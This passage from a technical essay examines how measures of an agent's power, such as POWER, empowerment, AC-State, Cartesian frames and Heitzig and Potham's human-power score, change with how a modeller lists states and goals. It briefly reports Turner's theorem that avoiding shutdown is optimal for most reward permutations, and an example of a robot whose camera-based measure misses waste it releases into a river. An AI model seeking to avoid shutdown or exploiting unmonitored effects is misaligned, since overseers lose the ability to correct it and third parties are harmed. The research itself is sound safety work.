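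They prove that if objective knowledge, meaning statements that some event is certain, doesn't settle whether another event happens, such a procedure can conclude at most that the other event's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof translates one event into many mutually exclusive ones. Suppose a procedure concluded, from no information, that an object is colourful with a probability above 0.1. We could translate "colourful" into any of eleven mutually exclusive events, and the procedure would have to give each of them a probability above 0.1, so the total would be more than 1. For a lower threshold, the same argument works with more events.

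Halpern and Koller's second theorem shows that no representation-independent procedure can make even a weak and natural assumption of independence, which is to treat two subjects as independent when we have information about only one of them. Suppose we know only that a coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and we treat the coin and the rain as independent. Say they match if the coin lands heads and it rains, or lands tails and it stays dry. A match then has a probability of 1/2, whatever the probability of rain. But "match" translates faithfully into "the wind is from the north", because each can be true or false whichever way the coin lands. It also translates into "from the east" and "from the south", so three mutually exclusive events would each have a probability of 1/2, which is impossible.

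These results don't rule out every representation-independent procedure. Halpern and Koller describe one that infers "at least 1/3" from "at least 1/4" and otherwise draws only deductive conclusions, though it has no obvious use. In an earlier version of their paper, they claimed that a mild condition about irrelevant information would reduce all such procedures to near-deduction, but Jaeger (1996) showed that it doesn't. A stronger condition they call robustness does have that effect. It requires conclusions to still hold after adding any statement that links the original terms to new ones without restricting the original terms.

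One response is that a choice of language carries information, so conclusions should depend on it. Halpern and Koller partly agree, but one of their examples bears on letting an agent's sensors define its states. Suppose two agents have different sensors and neither has observed anything yet. If their conclusions depended on their vocabularies, they could disagree about the distance to a tree, and each would change its mind if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable.

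### Indifference between goals

A modeller who computes POWER is in a similar position. The transition graph gives objective information about what the agent can do, but the modeller has to add probabilities for goals. Under the IID prior, the chosen split cut L's chance of being the best end from 1/2 to 1/3.

The disjoint-copies argument shows that no other prior could avoid this. Suppose some method gave R a probability above 0.1 of being strictly the best end, however we described the ends. In a fork with eleven ends, we could treat any one of them as R and the other ten as versions of L. Each end would then have a probability above 0.1 of being strictly the best, so these probabilities would again sum to more than 1.

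The rule behind the IID prior is close to the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities, which philosophers call the partition problem. For continuous quantities, the best-known example is Joseph Bertrand's 1889 paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle.

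The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that we should look for a prior that stays the same under changes that ought not to matter. Halpern and Koller note that for some problems this determines a unique prior. In Bertrand's problem, for example, 1/2 is the only answer that stays the same when the circle moves or changes size. But this approach is less helpful for goals. The obvious requirement is that renaming the states shouldn't matter, and the IID prior already satisfies it. Renaming only permutes the entries of a given list of states, so this requirement doesn't determine how long the list should be.

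### Weaker demands

Halpern and Koller suggest deciding which translations are reasonable and requiring invariance only under those. They might refine "colourful" into "red, blue or green", but they see no reason to translate "red" into "sparrow". Their method starts from a set of prior distributions for each description and updates each prior as little as possible to fit new information. They prove that the conclusions stay the same under a faithful translation exactly when the translation maps one set of priors onto the other. Maximum entropy starts from the uniform prior, so its conclusions don't change when the translation splits every state into the same number of copies.

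A partial version of this holds for random goals. If both ends of the fork have a lamp with a switch, left is again best for half of all goals, but POWER still rises to 4/5 at the start and 2/3 at L.

With a larger set of priors, the method's conclusions can survive more translations. Halpern and Koller consider, for example, the set of all priors that treat a description's variables as independent. With this set, the method assumes independence by default, and its conclusions survive when a modeller refines each variable separately or lists the variables in a different order. They can fail under translations that mix variables, such as the one from "match" to the wind.

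A measure of power can meet the condition if the modeller translates the goals along with the states. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a goal is a set of states, so "be at R" becomes "be at R1 or R2" when the list of states includes the lamp. With ζ = 2 and no discount, a person who never makes mistakes then has 1 bit of power at the fork, whether a draught or a switch controls the lamp. If the modeller instead makes each end state a separate goal, the person has 0.58 bits with the draught and 1.58 bits with the switch.

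Heitzig and Potham say that axioms about model refinement could have helped them choose the formula for C_g, but they left the axioms out because stating them would have required complicated notation. They call for independent testing of the whole approach, partly because a model with poorly chosen granularity or goals could be convenient but inaccurate.

Another approach that asks for less is to rank states without scoring them, which Turner and colleagues do by permuting rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that a state clearly offers more options than another if it offers all of the other's options and more. Turner and colleagues' theorems use a looser condition, that the first state's options include the second's after some renaming of states. Then, whatever the discount factor and the distribution over rewards, at least as many permutations make the first state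 more powerful as make the second more powerful.

The looser condition depends on the list of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* applies it to a small model with four states where the agent can stay forever, one of which is shutdown. When only the long-run average reward matters, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the permutations of any reward function. Suppose the modeller instead lists shutdown as three states, which differ in the colour of a standby light that the agent can choose. There are then three shutdown states and three other states where the agent can stay forever, and the theorem guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the permutations.

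The stricter condition needs no prior over goals, because an agent with all of another state's options can do at least as well on every goal. We get the same condition if we rank one state above another only when the ranking holds under every possible prior, just as a deduction must hold under every probability distribution. Adding detail to the description can remove such a ranking but never reverse it, so no split could put L above the start of the fork.

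But coarse descriptions can still rank situations in opposite orders, as the row sensor and the column sensor do with the two grid positions. In a model that records both rows and columns, the stricter condition doesn't rank those positions against each other, or neighbouring squares on an open floor. If the state includes a log of every action, the condition can rank a situation only against those that can follow from it.

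## Measures that start from something other than states

A measure that uses only the transition graph can't distinguish a copy from a new place, so it needs another source of information about which differences count. Some researchers use the agent's predictions or the effects of its actions, while others start from a set of possible worlds or a set of goals. In the fork example, each approach has to determine whether R1 and R2, the lit and dark versions of the right-hand end, are one option or two.

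### Histories that predict the same future

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure, builds its states from a record of readings. Two pasts belong to the same state if and only if they give the same prediction of the future, a rule that *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the causal equivalence principle. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that these causal states are the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*, any other grouping of pasts that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states, except in cases with zero probability. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the resulting model as a system's unique optimal predictor of minimal size.

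A unique smallest list seems to solve the problem of copies. If the agent's sensor shows only its place, every past that ends at R leads to the same prediction, that the sensor will show R forever. The list therefore leaves out the lamp and any log that the sensor doesn't show, and it has three entries.

But a causal state describes what will happen, including what the agent will do. If the agent at the fork always goes left, its record contains the start and L but never R, so R isn't on the list of causal states. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* also distinguishes recurrent states, which a system keeps returning to, from transient ones, which it leaves for good. The start of the fork is transient, so a study that kept only recurrent states would discard the only state where the agent has a choice.

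Predictive state representations use predictions that do not depend on the agent's habits. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) credits the idea to Littman and Sutton and to later work by Singh and colleagues. A test is a series of actions and observations that the agent could carry out. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) treats the actions in a test as interventions, so the prediction is about what the agent would see if it pressed "right", however rarely it does so. The agent's state is a list of probabilities for a few core tests, from which a modeller can calculate the probability of every other test. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats two histories as the same state if they give the core tests the same probabilities.

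With a sensor that shows only the place, three tests are enough for the fork.

| History so far | "Left" shows L | "Right" shows L | "Left" shows R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrived at L | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrived at R | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For example, the probability that "right" shows R is the first column minus the second plus the third, which gives 1, 0 and 1 for the three rows. If the sensor also shows the lamp, the modeller needs a fourth test, such as whether "left" shows R with the lamp lit. R1 and R2 then give different predictions and become separate states, regardless of whether a draught or a switch controls the lamp. With one random reward per state, POWER goes back to 31/48 or 3/4.

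So predictions reproduce the distinctions the sensor makes, with two useful corrections. First, a difference can count before the sensor shows it. If a lit lamp attracts a visitor an hour later, pressing "right, lit" and pressing "right, dark" lead to different states even though the readings on arrival are identical. Second, a difference in the current reading doesn't count if it has no effect on later readings. In Turner's example, a screen shows the last button press in one corner. An agent at L with two buttons has one bit of empowerment over readings, because the readings differ. But the last press has no effect on later readings, so all histories that end at L are the same predictive state, and empowerment over predictive states is 0. This correction fails if the screen displays the whole log, because every later reading then contains every earlier press.

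### States that keep only what the agent controls

Another way to build states is to keep only the parts of an image that reveal what the agent did. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) studies AC-State, a method that works this way. The agent acts and records what its camera sees. One network, the encoder, reduces each image to a code, and another takes two codes from different moments and predicts the action the agent took at the earlier one. Among the encoders that allow the best predictions, the method picks the one with the fewest codes. Clouds passing behind the agent don't help predict its actions, so the chosen encoder leaves them out.

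At the fork, the encoder can ignore a lamp that flickers in a draught, just as it can ignore the clouds. An agent that arrives at R must have gone right, whether the lamp is lit or dark, so R1 and R2 share a code. Empowerment over the codes is 1 bit, and POWER with one random reward per code is 2/3, instead of the 31/48 it would be if R1 and R2 had separate rewards. If the agent controls the lamp with a switch, the lamp shows which right-hand button the agent pressed. The encoder then has to keep the lamp, so empowerment is 1.58 bits and POWER is 3/4. Two buttons that both mean "left" need no extra code, because the images can't show which one was pressed.

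The gap between the two moments has to be long enough, or the encoder may merge squares that are far apart. Suppose an agent on a circular track of 300 squares can step forward, step back or stay, and the squares are coloured red, green and blue in rotation. For moments one step apart, red followed by green means the agent moved forward, red followed by blue means it moved back, and red followed by red means it stayed. Three codes are therefore enough to predict every action perfectly, and the smallest encoder keeps only the colour. The agent can reach 11 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 3.46 bits, but three codes allow at most 1.58 bits. With longer gaps the colours are no longer enough, since an agent that is on red and then on red again three steps later may have stayed still or moved three squares.

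The same thing happened with a real robot arm in the 2022 experiments. As the theory had predicted, a model trained on single steps merged three distant arm positions, at the centre-left, centre and centre-right. Autoencoders also failed to recover the arm's positions, while AC-State recovered them perfectly. This is a reason for caution about the autoencoder that supplied the auxiliary goal in the SafeLife tests of AUP.

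*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the assumptions of the proof behind AC-State. The sets of controllable states and actions must be finite, actions must have deterministic effects on those states, and the noise must not depend on the actions. The agent must also be able to get from any controllable state to any other within a fixed number of steps, and the gaps between images must cover at least that many steps. The fork fails the reachability condition because nobody leaves L, so a modeller would have to add roads back to the start. *Sensorimotor World Models* uses single steps, continuous states and no limit on the number of codes, and it acknowledges that the guarantee doesn't apply to its method.

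Even where the guarantee holds, the things an agent can control aren't necessarily the things that matter. A dial with 100 positions shows exactly how the agent set it, so the encoder keeps all 100, even if the differences between them don't matter. The encoder can also drop things that people care about. If the agent sees from the start that it is raining at L, the rain gives no information about the agent's actions and doesn't change where the roads lead, so the codes leave it out, even though an agent that wants to stay dry would choose its road based on the rain.

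### Options, environments and possible worlds

Cartesian frames, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant developed, do without transitions altogether. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. A finite frame is a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. This is the fork when a draught controls the lamp:

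| | Draught lights the lamp | Draught leaves it dark |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | L | L |
| Go right | R1 | R2 |

With a switch, the table has three rows and one column, containing L, R1 and R2.

The theory merges identical rows, because a duplicate row gives the agent nothing new, and it merges identical columns too. The result is called the biextensional collapse, and two frames that collapse to the same table count as the same situation. The collapse removes a second "left" button, for example, and any condition of the environment that doesn't change the entries.

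A modeller changes the level of detail by applying a function that maps each detailed world to a coarser one. If R1 and R2 both become R, the two columns for the draught become identical, as do the two right-hand rows for the switch, and both tables collapse to the original fork. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the distinctions come from the agent's tastes. The function maps snacks to how much the agent enjoys them, with apples and oranges at 2 and chocolate at 3. Four environments, which differ in the fruit on offer and in whether there is chocolate, collapse to two.

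*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* says that an agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. A set that the agent can both ensure and prevent is controllable. With the draught, the agent can ensure "R1 or R2" but not R1 alone, and with the switch it can ensure either. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that coarsening preserves these abilities. If a set of detailed worlds corresponds exactly to a set of coarse ones, the agent can ensure one if and only if it can ensure the other.

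Merging the two river banks in a transition model gave the agent a crossing that didn't exist. This can't happen in a frame, because each entry records the outcome of a complete plan in a complete environment, and the coarsening comes afterwards. But coarsening can change what an agent can observe. In this theory, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has another option that matches the first when the fact is true and the second when it is false. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI has to say whether a number is prime. It can calculate the answer, which makes it hot, or answer without thinking and stay cool. The AI can observe whether the number is prime if the worlds record only the number and the answer, but not if they also record its temperature, because no option gives correct answers while staying cool.

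Garrabrant and colleagues don't define a power score, but the simplest candidate is the logarithm of the number of distinct rows. This gives 1 bit with the draught and 1.58 bits with the switch, falling to 1 bit when R1 and R2 become one world. Counting controllable sets can give a different result. On the icy fork, the table has one column where the tyres grip and one where they slip, and going right leads to L if they slip. Every row therefore contains L, so the agent can't prevent L and controls nothing, like an agent stuck at L. The table has two distinct rows, so the logarithm is still 1 bit. Neither result depends on whether the tyres slip half the time or one time in a million, because a frame contains no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to later work.

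*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has a similar case in which a meteor may strike before the agent is born. If the model includes that possibility, the agent controls nothing, although it would control whether it carried an umbrella if we assumed the meteor away. A modeller therefore has to decide which environments to list as well as which worlds. The framework does not help with choosing the worlds, and *Category-theory-first approaches* notes that a frame basically assumes we already have a set of possible worlds.

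### A list of human goals

Heitzig and Potham start from the goals a person might have. Their score is log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum runs over those goals and C is the person's capability for each one. C is 1 once the person has attained the goal and 0 if the world ends before they do. Otherwise, C is the expected capability at the next step multiplied by a discount factor.

They derive this formula from requirements on the score. It should depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, rise with each capability, and stay the same when the list gains a goal that the person can't attain. With an independence condition, these requirements make the score an increasing function of a sum over goals. Delaying every goal equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives more power, so each term in the sum must be C raised to an exponent ζ. The preference for reliable choices puts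 ζ above 1, and the axiom about independent games requires the logarithm.

A draught can affect the score because of the reliability requirement. Heitzig and Potham want a choice between two certain outcomes to give more power than a choice between two coin tosses. If every lamp state is a separate goal, a fork with a draughty lamp at each end is a choice between two coin tosses, so its score at ζ = 2 falls from 1 bit to 0. At ζ = 1 it would stay at 1 bit, because the probabilities would still add up to 2. If only R has a lamp, and the modeller lists k equally likely versions of R as k goals, the score at ζ = 2 is log₂(1 + 1/k). For 100 versions that is 0.014 bits, hardly more than at L.

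Their main argument for ζ = 2 is symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If nature picks one of the k at random whatever the person does, the score is (1−ζ) log₂ k. They interpret this as nature having all the power, and find it natural for the score to be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2. If a coin toss decides which road an agent takes at the fork, the agent therefore has −1 bit.

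The first requirement gives every goal on the list equal weight, so the choice of list matters a great deal. The only condition is that each state must satisfy at least one goal. A modeller could list "be at L", "be at R" and "be at either end", and someone stuck at L would then have 1 bit of power because they attain two goals, even though they have no choice. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the earlier paper by Heitzig and Potham, recommends that each course of events satisfy exactly one goal if the score's range is to be symmetric around 0. Following this recommendation would also rule out overlapping goals like these.

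Heitzig and Potham recognize that the score is distorted when some goals come in many more variants than others. In an appendix they suggest avoiding a separate list of goals by making every state a goal, which makes the score depend on the states again. With almost no discounting, the start of the fork has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because being at the start is now a goal too. The start has 1.32 bits with the draught and 2 with the switch. Their framework also assumes that no state ever recurs, so if someone spends ten steps at L, the state must include a clock. "At L, first step" and each later state are then separate goals, all certain to be reached, and the person has log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits without having any choice. If the state includes a log of ten presses on three buttons, everyone has about 16.4 bits everywhere.

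The goals in Heitzig and Potham's one experiment were also states. A simulated person in a small gridworld stood behind a locked door, and the robot had to increase the person's power to reach any open cell, without knowing which cell the person wanted. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Listing each cell as four separate cells would not have changed the robot's behaviour, because it multiplies the sum over goals by four everywhere, and Heitzig and Potham chose formulas for that behaviour that ignore such common factors. But if there were two locked rooms of the same size and the map divided one into smaller cells, a robot with a single key would tend to open that one.

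Uneven detail can also favour one person over another. To combine people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is a person's score and a higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. Suppose Anna and Ben stand at identical forks with lamp switches, but the list gives Anna two goals, defined only by place, and Ben three, which also take the lamp into account. Anna then scores 1 bit and Ben 1.58 bits. With ξ = 1, building a new road for Anna raises the total from 0.26 to 0.58, while building one for Ben raises it to only 0.42. The robot would choose to help Anna because her goals were described in less detail.

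The modeller must also supply a model of how people choose. If a person is 20 times as likely to press the button they want as any particular other button, the score is highest with a menu of 19 options, while a robot maximizing empowerment would keep adding more. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what language models have learned about the world and about people. They expect to need statistical data on human goals, but not data on any particular person.

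### Goals with short descriptions

A list of goals could also come from a programming language. Under a simplicity prior, a goal whose shortest description takes ℓ bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. In the online exchange about action logs, ofer told Turner that such a prior would have a similar effect to restricting the goals.

The prior handles copies well. In a small language where "be at L" and "be at R" take 2 bits each, specifying a particular copy of R takes 2 more bits plus the copy's number. With two copies, the number takes 1 bit. The weights are then 1/4 for L, 1/4 for R, and 1/32 for each copy, so going left is best for 4/9 of the total weight. With 512 copies, each number takes 9 bits. The longer numbers exactly offset the larger count, so the 512 goals together still weigh 1/16 and the share stays at 4/9. Under the IID prior it would be 1/513.

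A log of actions is treated similarly. A goal that gives an arbitrary yes or no to every possible series of ten presses on two buttons takes about 1,024 bits to write down, so goals of that kind have almost no weight. Goals about a single press are short and still count.

However, the description lengths depend on the language. Another language might have 2-bit words for "lit room" and "dark room" and require a longer phrase for "either room". Left is then best for about a third of the total weight, as under the IID prior after the chosen split. By a standard result, if a program of c bits translates descriptions from one language into another, no goal's shortest description can grow by more than c bits. When each language can translate the other in 10 bits, the relative odds of two groups of goals can differ between the languages by a factor of at most 2²⁰, about a million. That bound is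 useful when one group outweighs the other by 10¹⁹⁶ to 1, but not for the fork. A modeller can also design a language in which any chosen goal has the shortest description.

### Who supplies the distinctions

The table shows how many options R counts as, relative to L. The last row uses the small language with version numbers, and the row for human goals assumes the goals are listed by place.

| Starting point | Draught | Switch | Who supplies the distinctions |
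|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted readings that include the lamp | 2 | 2 | The designer of the sensor |
| Effects of actions on those readings | 1 | 2 | The designer of the sensor, and whoever decides what the agent can do |
| Possible worlds that record the lamp | 1 | 2 | Whoever lists the worlds |
| Human goals | 1 | 1 | Whoever lists the goals |
| Short descriptions | 1.25 | 1.25 | The designer of the language |

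The methods in the first two rows have a weakness that the lamp example doesn't show. The factory robot can release waste into a river outside its camera's view. Its predictions are the same whether the valve is open or shut, and its images don't show whether it opened the valve, so both methods merge the two situations. A frame separates them if its worlds include the state of the river. A list of human goals separates them if it includes clean water, and a simplicity prior gives clean water some weight in any language that can describe it. If the robot also has a dial with 100 positions in view of its camera, a score based on how its actions change its images gives it 6.64 bits for the dial and nothing for the valve.
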